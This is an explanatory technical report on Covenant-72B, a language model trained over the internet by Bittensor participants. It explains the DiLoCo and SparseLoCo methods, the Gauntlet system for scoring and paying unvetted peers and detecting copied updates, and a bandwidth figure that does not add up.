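# Covenant-72B: training a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet

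## Covenant-72B, Bittensor and the problem of training over the internet

On 10 March 2026 Templar, a project of the company Covenant AI, announced Covenant-72B, a large language model with 72.7 billion parameters. Developers usually train models of that size inside a data centre, on large numbers of chips wired closely together. Covenant-72B was trained on machines in many places that exchanged their results over ordinary internet links. The machines' owners could join without anyone's approval and earned coins through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for AI work. The announcement date comes from *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an article on the blog of BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain vendor. Training had ended by 9 February, when *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* was already online at The Tao Daily, a Bittensor news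 site.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account of the run. Two of its nine authors belong to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and most of the others to Covenant AI. The company released the finished model, several checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters from earlier in training) and a version trained further for conversation, all under the Apache License 2.0. This licence lets anyone run, alter and redistribute the model, including commercially, provided they keep the licence text and notices.

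Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B*, the model's download page, describes it as the largest model trained with fully open participation, and the first at its scale. (0G Labs, another company, claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model earlier.) The model is dated as a product. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, rates it level with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, in his newsletter *ImportAI 449*. The run is interesting for its method and because strangers supplied the machines.

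### How Bittensor works and pays

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and add to by agreed rules. Bittensor uses one to distribute its coin, TAO, to people who do AI work. It splits that work into projects called subnets, each with its own task and way of judging results. Training Covenant-72B was the task of subnet 3, which was called Templar until April 2026 and has been called Teutonic since.

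Bittensor calls the participants who do the work on a subnet miners, a term borrowed from Bitcoin. Lidin and colleagues call them peers, which is clearer for this run. Each peer was a machine, or a group of machines, with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. To join, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One*, an owner opened a storage folder with an online service and used the blockchain to post its location and a key for reading it. The project calls this "permissionless" because there was no application and no list of approved participants. The hardware requirement still excluded nearly everybody, since eight B200s are data-centre equipment. At least 70 different peers contributed at some point, and the organisers capped the number whose work counted at any one time at 20.

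Validators score what each peer submits, and the scores determine whose work goes into the model and who gets paid. To become a validator, a participant must stake coins, which means locking them up as a deposit. On subnet 3, the validator with the largest stake, "or the most trustworthy one" in Templar Research's words, also kept the saved copies of the model that new and lagging peers used to catch up. Validators scored submissions using Gauntlet, a system Covenant AI had designed for unvetted participants.

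Peers earn newly issued coins, which Bittensor's users call emissions, so their pay depended on subnet 3's standing within Bittensor and the market price of TAO, not on anybody buying the model, which is free to download. A second article by BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes how a halving of emissions hurt the weaker subnets and left the stronger ones with relatively more. The same article reports that TAO rose from $180 to above $332 as news of the model spread, though a vendor's blog is weak evidence that the news caused the rise.

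People who write about Bittensor often call its coins "tokens". In this report, "token" always means what it does in language model research, a piece of text that is about three quarters of a word on average.

### What pre-training involves

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text, split into tokens, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Covenant-72B has 72,747,327,488 parameters and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are worthless. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a developer adjusts the parameters using a large amount of text. For Covenant-72B, this was about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all from web pages.

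The adjustment needs a measure of error, the loss. For a passage of n tokens it is

L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it),

where θ stands for all the parameters together and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, and the loss is the average of these costs. Researchers often report the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

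From the loss on a batch of text a computer can work out the gradient, a list with one number for every parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one parameter went up slightly. Moving every parameter a little in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

θ ← θ − η · g,

with g for the gradient and η, the learning rate, for the size of the step. Practical training uses a refinement such as AdamW, an optimizer that smooths the gradient over recent steps and rescales it separately for each parameter. Then the next batch follows. Each peer in the Covenant-72B run worked through 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or 393,216 tokens, and the run lasted about 186,000 steps.

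One machine would take far too long to do this, so developers divide up the text. In data-parallel training, the standard arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model. Each group computes a gradient on its own batch, the groups average their gradients in an operation called AllReduce, and each group applies the average to its own copy. Because every gradient is computed at the same θ, the average of R gradients is exactly the gradient of the R batches taken together, so the result is the same as if one machine had processed all the text.

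That equality holds only while the copies are identical. If they skip one exchange, each copy moves according to its own batch, and the next gradients are taken at R different points. Averaging them is then an approximation, which gets worse as the copies drift apart. With no exchange at all, the result would be R separate models, each trained on only a fraction of the text, and averaging their parameters once at the end is a poor substitute for regular exchanges. This is why data-parallel training synchronises at every step. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that, as a result, one slow machine delays all the others, and a failure can force the whole system to repeat the step.

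### The bandwidth problem

A gradient has one entry for each model parameter. At the usual full precision of 32 bits, or four bytes, per entry, an uncompressed gradient for 72.7 billion parameters is about 291 gigabytes. The Covenant-72B team planned for peers with 110 megabits per second of upload capacity and 500 of download. Sending 291 gigabytes at that upload speed would take 5.9 hours.

Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing for 30 steps, or about 40 seconds per step. A peer that computed for 40 seconds and then uploaded for nearly six hours would use its chips about 0.2% of the time, and uploading for 186,000 steps would take about 125 years. If each of 20 peers also downloaded the full updates of the 19 others at 500 megabits per second, every step would take another day. Halving the precision to 16 bits would halve the transfer times, but training would still be far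 too slow.

Data centres avoid this problem by paying for faster connections. The Tao Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* says links between servers in a training cluster run at 400 gigabits per second, more than 3,600 times the upload speed above. The same 291 gigabytes cross such a link in about six seconds. These links connect machines that are close together and run by one operator, so the chips have been concentrated in single buildings, controlled by organisations that can pay for them.

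Machines can communicate less by exchanging updates less often or by exchanging smaller ones. The Covenant-72B run did both, and the first method came from Google.

### DiLoCo: working alone, then comparing

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a method for training one model on several "islands" of chips with poor connections between them. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. The method adapts federated averaging, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and only occasionally pool the results.

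1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the text for H steps, usually with AdamW. These are the inner steps. Site i ends with its own parameters, θᵢ.
3. Each site computes the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ between where it started and where it finished.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. An outer optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. All sites copy the new θ and begin again.

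The difference Δᵢ is called a pseudo-gradient because it has the same form as a gradient and is used like one, but it sums H steps of movement, whereas a gradient describes the slope at one point. If the outer optimizer subtracts the average pseudo-gradient from the shared model, the result is the average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which accumulates updates from earlier rounds and moves further in directions that recur. A pseudo-gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, so the method reduces communication only because each site sends it once every H steps.

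In their main experiment, they trained a model of 150 million parameters for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, then divided the work among eight sites for another 64,000 steps, with an exchange every 500 steps. The final perplexity was 15.02. Data-parallel training with the same text and the same amount of computing, but an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. Running eight times as many steps one after another on a single site gave a better result, 14.72, but took eight times as long. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

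Those results were encouraging, but the largest model in the paper had only 400 million parameters, about 1/180 as many as Covenant-72B. The comparison may also have favoured DiLoCo somewhat, because the team tuned the outer optimizer's settings but not the inner optimizer's.

### How the method has held up

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, removed that doubt by tuning both methods. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary data-parallel training and with DiLoCo, searching for the best learning rate and batch size each time, and used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. Both methods trained on the same amount of text. DiLoCo's workers exchanged updates every 30 steps, the interval that Covenant AI later chose. The table gives DiLoCo's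 final loss relative to ordinary training, so a minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not run |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

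With careful tuning, eight copies no longer beat ordinary training at any model size, though they trail it by less as the model grows. The first column shows that a single copy does better than ordinary training, even with no other copies to exchange with. The outer momentum step is therefore a small improvement in itself. It offsets part of the harm from splitting the work, which also explains how two copies can beat ordinary training. It is less certain that the gap keeps narrowing above 2.4 billion parameters. With four copies, it was 0.18% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion, and the settings for those runs were predicted rather than found by a search.

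Covenant-72B lies well outside the range of this table, with seven times the parameters of the largest model there and up to 20 copies. However, Charles and colleagues fitted formulas to their results that can be extrapolated to its size. For ordinary training the loss is about 18.129 · N^(−0.0953), where N is the number of parameters, and for DiLoCo with M copies it is about 19.226 · N^(−0.0985) · M^(0.0116). With 72.7 billion parameters and 20 copies, the formulas give DiLoCo a loss about 1.4% higher than ordinary training. This is only a rough estimate, because even at 2.4 billion parameters the formulas differ from the measured losses by up to 1.1%, nearly as much as the predicted 1.4% difference. It suggests that training with DiLoCo would make a model of this size only modestly worse.

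Work from 2026 mostly supports that reading. Douillard, Rush and colleagues, again at Google, built a version in which sites no longer wait for one another. With eight copies, it matched ordinary training on standard tests at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. However, test scores are less sensitive than loss, so a gap of one percent could go unnoticed.

The number of copies remains the weak point. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) studied 8 to 96 copies. They call it well known that, with a fixed training budget, every increase in the number of copies makes the result worse. Belilovsky and another co-author, Thérien, also co-wrote the Covenant-72B report. They argue that part of the problem would exist even if the copies never drifted apart. AdamW rescales each copy's gradients before they are averaged, which gives a different result from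 averaging first. Each copy also estimates the right scale from only its own small share of the text, so the estimate is noisier. The effect is smaller with other inner optimizers and in larger models. Covenant-72B used AdamW and enough copies for the effect to matter, though the model's size should have reduced it.

The interval between exchanges also cannot grow without limit. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and concluded that larger models tolerate rarer exchanges better. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite for very long intervals. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 made little difference to a model of 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. The two findings cover different ranges, so both may be right. Together they are a reason not to rely on very long intervals for a model of 72 billion parameters.

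On a home-grade connection, though, DiLoCo alone would need very long intervals between exchanges. With an exchange every 30 steps, each Covenant-72B peer would have computed for 20 minutes and then uploaded for 5.9 hours. Even at 500 steps, the interval used in the 2023 paper, each peer would have computed for about five and a half hours and uploaded for slightly longer, leaving its chips idle more than half the time. Charles and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations of a 405-billion-parameter model. To keep its chips busy half the time, ordinary training needs links of 126.5 gigabits per second. DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps needs 2.0 gigabits per second, which is more than sixty times less but still eighteen times the upload speed of a Covenant-72B peer.

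Up to 14 approved participants trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet with DiLoCo. They exchanged updates every 100 steps and sent each value in 8 bits instead of 32. Each exchange took about 8.3 minutes after 38 minutes of computing. To train a model seven times larger over the internet connections it had in mind, Covenant AI needed much smaller updates. It set the interval between exchanges at 30 steps and compressed the pseudo-gradients more than 146-fold with a method called SparseLoCo.

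## Shrinking the updates that peers exchange

In SparseLoCo, a peer selects only the largest entries of its pseudo-gradient, rounds them very coarsely before sending them, and saves what it left out to add to its next update. *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-Training with SparseLoCo* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. All four authors also worked on Covenant-72B, so most of the evidence for SparseLoCo comes from the people who used it. Others can repeat the smaller experiments with the public code in one-covenant's GitHub repository, *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*, which contains the method and the three rival methods the paper compared it with.

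The individual techniques predate Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* mentions CocktailSGD, which both selected and rounded values in further training of models with up to 20 billion parameters, and MuLoCo, which added DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges to this combination. Covenant AI's own earlier method was CCLoco. Templar Research's *CCLoco* describes tests on a one-billion-parameter model in which each worker sent 0.8% of its values. The difficulty was selecting so few values without losing the benefit of DiLoCo's outer momentum.

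### One round, step by step

A round begins as in DiLoCo. Peer i takes 30 inner AdamW steps from the shared parameters θ to its own parameters θᵢ and computes the pseudo-gradient:

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

The peer then adds what it did not send in earlier rounds. It keeps this remainder in a private list eᵢ, the error-feedback store, which has one entry for every parameter and starts out as all zeros. Before adding the store, the peer multiplies it by a decay factor β, which was 0.95 for Covenant-72B:

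aᵢ = β · eᵢ + Δᵢ

Next, the peer cuts the accumulated update aᵢ into blocks of 4,096 entries. In each block it keeps the 64 entries furthest from zero, whether positive or negative, and drops the rest. Researchers call this top-k selection, here with k = 64. The peer rounds each surviving entry to one of four levels, which a computer can record in two bits. If Top₆₄ stands for the selection and Q for the rounding, the peer sends:

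sᵢ = Q(Top₆₄(aᵢ))

The peer subtracts what it sent from the accumulated update and stores the difference for the next round:

eᵢ ← aᵢ − sᵢ

Finally, every peer downloads the others' updates, averages them and takes the same step:

θ ← θ − α · (1/R) · Σ sᵢ

Here R is the number of peers whose updates count in that round, and α is the outer learning rate, which was 1 for most of the run. All peers apply the same updates to the same θ, so they end the round with identical models without sending the model itself.

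The four rounding levels can differ from one update to the next. The values arrive with a lookup table, scale and offset that turn each two-bit code back into a number, and a code change proposed by SmartDever02 (2025), a contributor to the training software, checks all three. Two bits would normally be too crude for training, but the store holds the rounding errors as well as the unselected entries, so later updates can correct these errors. Sarfi and colleagues found the same final loss, 2.70, with two bits per value as with the full 32. Training failed with one bit, at a loss of 4.79.

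### A small example

Suppose that a model has four parameters, that a peer may send one value per round, and that its training produces the same pseudo-gradient, (5, −3, 1, 0.5), every time. Leaving out the rounding, the first three rounds go like this:

| Round | Accumulated update | Sent | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, −3, 1, 0.5) | 5 | (0, −3, 1, 0.5) |
| 2 | (5, −5.85, 1.95, 0.975) | −5.85 | (5, 0, 1.95, 0.975) |
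| 3 | (9.75, −3, 2.85, 1.43) | 9.75 | (0, −3, 2.85, 1.43) |

In round 2 the second entry is 0.95 × (−3) + (−3) = −5.85, which is further from zero than 5, so the peer sends it. The third and fourth entries are smaller and take longer to build up. The peer sends the third in round 8, as 6.73, and the fourth in round 20, as 6.42. Without the store, the peer would send 5 in every round and the other three parameters would never change.

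The example also shows that the store loses a little of the update. Eight rounds of a pseudo-gradient of 1 add up to 8, but the peer sends only 6.73, because the decay shrinks the stored entries by 5% a round. An entry that waits 13 or 14 rounds loses half its value. Lidin and colleagues write that the store allows heavy selection "without information loss", but this would be strictly true only if β were 1.

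Some forgetting seems to help, however, perhaps because old entries were computed from an earlier version of the model. Sarfi and colleagues tried decay factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.999. The choice hardly mattered in two of three settings. In the third, where a model of 178 million parameters sent only 0.78% of its values after every 50 steps, the loss was 3.08 with a factor of 0.95 and 3.21 with 0.999.

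### Where the factor of 146 comes from

At full precision, a block of 4,096 values takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. A SparseLoCo peer sends only 64 of those values, using two bits for each value's level and 12 bits for its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096). That takes 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, a reduction of about 146.3 times. Covenant-72B's parameters fill exactly 17,760,578 such blocks, so one update is 1.99 gigabytes instead of 291.

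Positions take up six sevenths of the message. Dividing the model into blocks keeps the positions short, since a position within the whole model would need 37 bits instead of 12. The blocks also let each chip in a peer's machine compress its own part of the model separately. Using blocks makes little difference to training quality. In one comparison by Sarfi and colleagues, the loss was 2.72 with blocks and 2.73 without.

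A cleverer code could shorten the positions further. Twelve bits per position would also record the order in which the peer lists its 64 entries, and the receivers have no use for the order. The number of ways to choose 64 positions out of 4,096, ignoring order, is the binomial coefficient C(4096, 64), so the theoretical minimum is

log₂ C(4096, 64) / 64 ≈ 7.36 bits per position.

At that minimum the update would shrink by another third, to about 1.33 gigabytes, for a compression of about 219-fold. The two papers disagree about whether this is practical. Sarfi and colleagues describe a code that came within 0.6 bits of the minimum for other values of k, with negligible extra computation. Lidin and colleagues report that approaching the minimum caused significant overhead, and they used the plain 12 bits for Covenant-72B.

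Each peer's update is 146 times smaller, but the reduction in downloads is much less. In its usual ring form, AllReduce adds the machines' updates together as it passes them along, so each machine receives slightly less than two full updates' worth of data, however many machines take part. SparseLoCo's peers select different positions, so a running total would cover more positions, and get larger, with each update added. Each peer therefore downloads every other peer's update separately. With 20 peers, that is 19 × 1.99 = 37.8 gigabytes, about a fifteenth of the roughly 553 gigabytes each machine would receive with AllReduce at full precision. The reduction gets smaller as more peers join.

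Each peer uploaded its update once, to its folder on Cloudflare R2, an online storage service, and the other peers downloaded it from there. This suits connections that upload more slowly than they download, and it meant the peers did not have to connect to one another directly.

### Replacing DiLoCo's momentum

Sarfi and colleagues tested ways to compress DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients on models of 178 million parameters, with eight workers and an exchange every 15 steps. Ordinary DiLoCo, which sends all the values, reached a loss of 2.97. Adding only top-k selection and an error-feedback store, with 3.12% of the values sent, raised the loss to 3.30. SparseLoCo sent the same share of values and reached 2.91, matching ordinary data-parallel training with AdamW.

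The researchers' hypothesis, which fits the result, is that the outer momentum causes the trouble. At DiLoCo's usual setting of 0.9, momentum repeats an update in later rounds with shrinking strength, so a value sent once eventually moves the model by ten times its size. If every entry arrives in every round, this affects them all equally. With top-k selection, an entry that has built up in the store arrives as one large value, and momentum keeps repeating it while other entries are still waiting to be sent.

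Simply leaving out the momentum does not work either. For a model of 512 million parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without. SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, so something else has to provide the same benefit, and the store appears to do so. DiLoCo's momentum m follows the rule

m ← β · m + Δ,

with Δ as the average pseudo-gradient. The store follows the same rule, except that the peer then subtracts what it has sent. If it sends very little, the store stays close to a momentum that each peer keeps for itself.

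Sarfi and colleagues tested this idea in two stages, again with 512 million parameters. They first gave each worker its own momentum and averaged the results. The loss was 2.759, practically the same as DiLoCo's. The two methods had to match because averaging the workers' momenta gives exactly the momentum of their averaged updates, as they prove in an appendix. The second, more informative test removed the largest 25% of entries from each worker's momentum after every exchange, imitating what SparseLoCo does to the store. The loss was 2.761. Momentum therefore remains effective when its largest entries are regularly removed, although the workers in this test still sent complete updates.

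The choice of values also affects the loss, which was 2.74 when workers sent the largest 1.56% and 3.05 when they sent a random 1.56%.

### How much a peer should send

The main experiments used eight workers to train a 512-million-parameter model on 10.26 billion tokens of web text, from the collection that later supplied most of Covenant-72B's training data. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 (a perplexity of about 14.7). With an exchange every 15 steps, SparseLoCo reached 2.70 (about 14.9) and DiLoCo 2.76 (about 15.8). DeMo, which sends selected values after every step, reached 2.83 (about 16.9).

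SparseLoCo's result of 2.70 came from sending 3.12% of the values, twice the share that Covenant-72B's peers sent. The table shows how the final loss changed with the share of values sent and the number of inner steps.

| Share of values sent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (DiLoCo) | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| 0.78% | 2.79 | 2.97 | 3.09 |
| 1.56%, as in Covenant-72B | 2.74 | 2.89 | 3.02 |
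| 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| 12.5% | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| 25% | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.82 |

Sarfi and colleagues conclude that SparseLoCo beats DiLoCo at every interval they tried, which is true if the share of values sent can rise with the interval. A peer that trains for longer noticeably changes more parameters, so it has more to send. At an interval of 100 steps, SparseLoCo had to send at least 12.5% of the values to beat DiLoCo, which would compress updates only 18-fold with Covenant-72B's plain 12-bit positions. Sending too much can also hurt, because it empties the peer's store until the method becomes DiLoCo without outer momentum.

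Covenant-72B used a 1.56% share and 30 steps, which falls between the 15-step and 50-step columns. At this share, the loss was 0.02 lower than DiLoCo's at 15 steps and 0.08 higher at 50. The pattern was similar with 16 workers, which is closer to the number of peers in the run, with losses of 2.76 against DiLoCo's 2.77 at 15 steps and 2.92 against 2.87 at 50. A small model at 30 steps would therefore probably have a loss close to DiLoCo's, perhaps slightly higher.

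The table's results are probably worse than a long run would give. The small models trained for only about 2,450 steps, which allows 49 exchanges at an interval of 50 and 24 at an interval of 100. Sending 1.56% of the values 49 times amounts to about three quarters of a value per parameter, so each worker must have finished with many entries that it had never sent. Covenant-72B went through about 6,200 rounds. A peer that stayed for all of them could have sent each parameter's entry 97 times on average, with far more chances to send what had built up in the store. The researchers also tuned every method at an interval of 15 steps and reused those settings for the longer intervals, so the two right-hand columns are less reliable for both DiLoCo and SparseLoCo.

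The gap in loss between SparseLoCo and ordinary training also seems to be smaller for larger models. The largest controlled comparison used a model of two billion parameters and 16 workers, with an exchange every 50 steps. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.34, SparseLoCo reached 2.36 while sending 6.25% of the values, and DiLoCo reached 2.37. SparseLoCo's loss was thus 0.9% above that of ordinary training, compared with 4.8% for a model of 512 million parameters under otherwise the same arrangement. Part of the improvement may be because the larger model was tuned afresh.

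Covenant-72B is 37 times larger again, and its peers sent a quarter of that share of values. Nobody has trained a model of the same size on the same text by ordinary means, which Sarfi and colleagues call impractical because of the cost. Their experiments also kept the same workers throughout. In an open run, a peer that leaves takes its store with it, and whatever it had not yet sent is lost. The experiments therefore make it plausible that heavy compression did little harm to Covenant-72B, but they don't measure how much it did.

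### Checking the 70-second exchange

Lidin and colleagues report that with 20 peers, the pause between periods of computing averaged 70 seconds. The pause covers compression, the exchange of updates and the shared step. This average is inconsistent with their assumption that no peer's connection exceeds 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads.

One update of 1.99 gigabytes is 15.9 billion bits. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds, twice the reported total of 70 seconds. Downloading 19 such updates at 500 megabits per second takes 605 seconds. Peers cannot download updates that the others have not uploaded, so the whole exchange should take about 750 seconds, or twelve and a half minutes. Finishing the downloads alone within 70 seconds would require at least 4.3 gigabits per second.

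The 70-second figure first appeared in connection with a test that Sarfi and colleagues describe, which used a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 peers. During their measurements, the test machine never exceeded 500 megabits per second down or 110 up. The Covenant-72B report assumes these observed speeds. A forum post by Templar AI, as Covenant AI was then called, repeats the 70 seconds and the 500 megabits per second without explaining them.

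Different compression settings in the test would not close the gap. Of the updates for which Sarfi and colleagues give a size per value, the smallest contain 32 values per block, at 10.9 bits each. For a model of Covenant-72B's size, such an update would be about 0.77 gigabytes, and the exchange would still take nearly five minutes at the stated speeds.

The limits might apply to each of a peer's eight chips instead of the whole machine. The peer would then have 880 megabits per second for uploads and 4 gigabits for downloads, and the exchange would take about 94 seconds. A mix-up between megabits and megabytes would have the same effect, since a byte is eight bits. An earlier measurement also suggests that the speeds were higher than stated. Lidin and colleagues report an exchange time of 12 seconds under the same limits, for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 peers. With Covenant-72B's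 compression settings, that model's transfers would take 65 seconds at the stated speeds. At eight times those speeds they would take 8 seconds, which leaves about 4 seconds for the other work.

However, both papers state the limits per "node", meaning a whole machine, and nothing in the software suggests that each chip had its own connection. In January 2026, *revert/TP* (joellidin, 2026) added a check that rejects updates uploaded in separate pieces, which suggests that each peer uploaded its update whole. Even eight times the stated speeds would not quite be enough to reach 70 seconds. Neither the papers nor these code changes explain the discrepancy. The simplest guess is that the machines had much faster connections than the papers say, which would not be surprising for servers with eight B200 chips.

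The discrepancy affects Lidin and colleagues' comparison with INTELLECT-1, whose exchanges took 8.3 minutes. If INTELLECT-1's 14 participants used ring AllReduce with 8-bit values, each received about 18.6 gigabytes per exchange, at an average of about 300 megabits per second. At that speed, Covenant-72B's exchange would take about 18 minutes, and a DiLoCo exchange with 8-bit values would take about an hour for the same model and number of peers. SparseLoCo would still be more than three times as fast as DiLoCo, but the rest of the reported advantage over INTELLECT-1 would have to come from faster connections.

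## Scoring and paying peers that nobody has vetted

Every update included in a round's average changed Covenant-72B for all peers, and good updates earned money. An unvetted owner might send made-up numbers instead of training, copy an update that another peer had just uploaded, or register several times and send the same update under each registration. Someone could also deliberately send an update that made the model worse. Owners could also cause trouble by accident, if their machine fell behind the others or they broke the training code while rewriting it to earn more.

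INTELLECT-1's organisers avoided most of this by approving the participants. Covenant AI relied instead on its scoring system, Gauntlet. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe how Gauntlet works and why they rejected the usual alternative. In that method, a verifier repeats part of a peer's work to check that the peer followed its instructions exactly, so it would also reject a peer that improved on its instructions, for instance by training on more text than required. Gauntlet's validators measure an update's effect on the model, which leaves peers' owners free to compete over how they produce it.

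### Measuring the effect of an update

A validator keeps an up-to-date copy of the shared model θ. To score a peer's pseudo-gradient Δ, it computes the loss on a small batch of text D, applies a reduced version of the update and computes the loss again:

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − c · α · Δ, D)

Here α is the learning rate of the real update and c is a number below 1. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is +0.002. A harmful update raises the loss and gets a negative score. Computing a loss takes far less work than training, so a validator can score several peers in each round.

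The factor c is needed because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many. For a short step s = c · α, the score is approximately

s · (g · Δ) − ½ · s² · (Δᵀ H Δ),

where g is the gradient on the batch and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes along the way. The first term is positive when the update points downhill. The second is usually a cost, and noise in the update increases it. Halving the step halves the benefit but cuts the cost to a quarter. In practice, Gauntlet's designers found that steps that were too large produced more negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

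Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) used the same basic idea earlier in *Zeno*, which scored each update by how much it reduced the loss, minus a penalty for the update's size, and averaged only the best-scoring updates. They proved that training still converges when most workers are faulty, as long as at least one worker is sound and the server discards at least as many updates as there are faulty workers. However, their server scores every update before using any, on data it picks after the updates have arrived. A Gauntlet validator evaluates only a few randomly chosen peers per round and must judge the rest on past performance, so the proof doesn't cover Gauntlet.

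### Why ranks replace raw scores

LossScores compare poorly across rounds, because the same peer using the same method could get very different scores even in neighbouring rounds. Rankings within a round were more informative, and peers that processed more text tended to rank higher.

Suppose a validator evaluates peers A and B in one round, and they score 0.010 and 0.012. Later, when the model has become harder to improve, the validator evaluates B and C, and they score 0.003 and 0.004. These comparisons suggest that C is the best of the three and A is the worst, because C beat B and B beat A. Ranking the peers by average score would give the opposite order.

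Gauntlet turns such results into a rating with OpenSkill, a system for multiplayer games that Vivek Joshy published in *OpenSkill* (2024). *PandaSkill* (2025), a study of professional video-game players, explains that OpenSkill treats a player's skill as a normal distribution and updates its average and uncertainty after every game. In Gauntlet, each round is a game in which the evaluated peers are ranked by their LossScores on random text. A peer keeps its rating in rounds when no validator evaluates it.

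The designers tested the rating on three simulated peers, none of which tried to deceive the validator. One processed the default 400,000 tokens per round, one processed 800,000, and one paused for three rounds early on, then continued with an outdated model. Their LossScores fluctuated between rounds, but their ratings soon diverged, with the faster peer on top and the outdated one falling behind.

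### Detecting copied work

A copied update lowers the loss exactly as much as the original, so its LossScore is just as good. To expose copying, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own text in every round. Training partly fits the particular passages a peer has worked on, so an honest update usually lowers the loss more on those passages than on other text. The validator computes the LossScore on some of the assigned text and again on random text. It records v = +1 if the assigned text gives the higher score and v = −1 if the random text does, and keeps a running average for each peer:

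m ← γ · m + (1 − γ) · v

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old results fade. If the assigned text wins with probability p, the average settles around 2p − 1, so a peer that wins nine comparisons out of ten ends up near 0.8. A peer that copies does no better on its assigned text than on any other, so it wins about half its comparisons and m stays near zero. The comparison also works against multiple registrations. If an owner registers five names, each with different assigned text, but trains on the text of only one and sends the same update under all five, the other four look like copies.

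A short upload window at the end of the round makes copying even harder, because peers have little time to find someone else's update, download it and upload it again.

### Quick checks on the rest

Because these evaluations cover only a few peers per round, validators also run checks that need less compute on a larger group, which always includes the peers whose updates are in use. A peer fails if its update is missing, early, late or in the wrong format. It also fails if its copy of the model differs too much from the validator's. An early version of Gauntlet let the copies drift apart, and the designers struggled to tell whether a low score came from a bad update or from the difference between the models.

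To measure the drift, each peer also uploads two values from every tensor, the blocks of numbers in which the software stores the parameters. With N values in total, the validator computes

SyncScore = (1 / (α · N)) · Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(peer)|.

In Gauntlet's first version, each round moved every parameter up or down by exactly α, so the score roughly indicated how many updates a peer had missed. The limit was 3. Because movements in opposite directions cancel out, a peer could miss more than three updates and still pass. It would fail after missing four if every parameter had moved the same way each time, but would typically have to miss about 15 if the directions were random.

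Every failed check multiplies m by 0.75, so five failures leave a peer with about 24% of its score. This limits what an owner can gain by earning a good rating and then switching the machine off, which Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated introduction to subnet 3, calls "free-riding". *τemplar* gives the length of a round in an early run as 84 seconds, so five failures would have taken seven minutes. Covenant-72B's rounds lasted about 21 minutes, so if the penalty was the same, five failures would have taken about an hour and three quarters.

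### From scores to pay

The final score combines the running average with the OpenSkill rating:

PeerScore = m · LossRating

Gauntlet multiplies a peer's rating by its m, so a peer needs both to be high. A copier whose updates earn an excellent rating still scores near zero because its m is near zero.

The validator then measures how far each peer's score lies above the lowest score, squares that distance and divides by the total for all peers:

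shareₚ = (PeerScoreₚ − lowest)² / Σ (PeerScoreₖ − lowest)²

Each peer's share of the money is proportional to the square of its lead over the lowest-scoring peer, which gets nothing. If three other peers lead by 1, 2 and 3 points, the squares are 1, 4 and 9, so they get 7%, 29% and 64%. Without squaring, they would get 17%, 33% and 50%.

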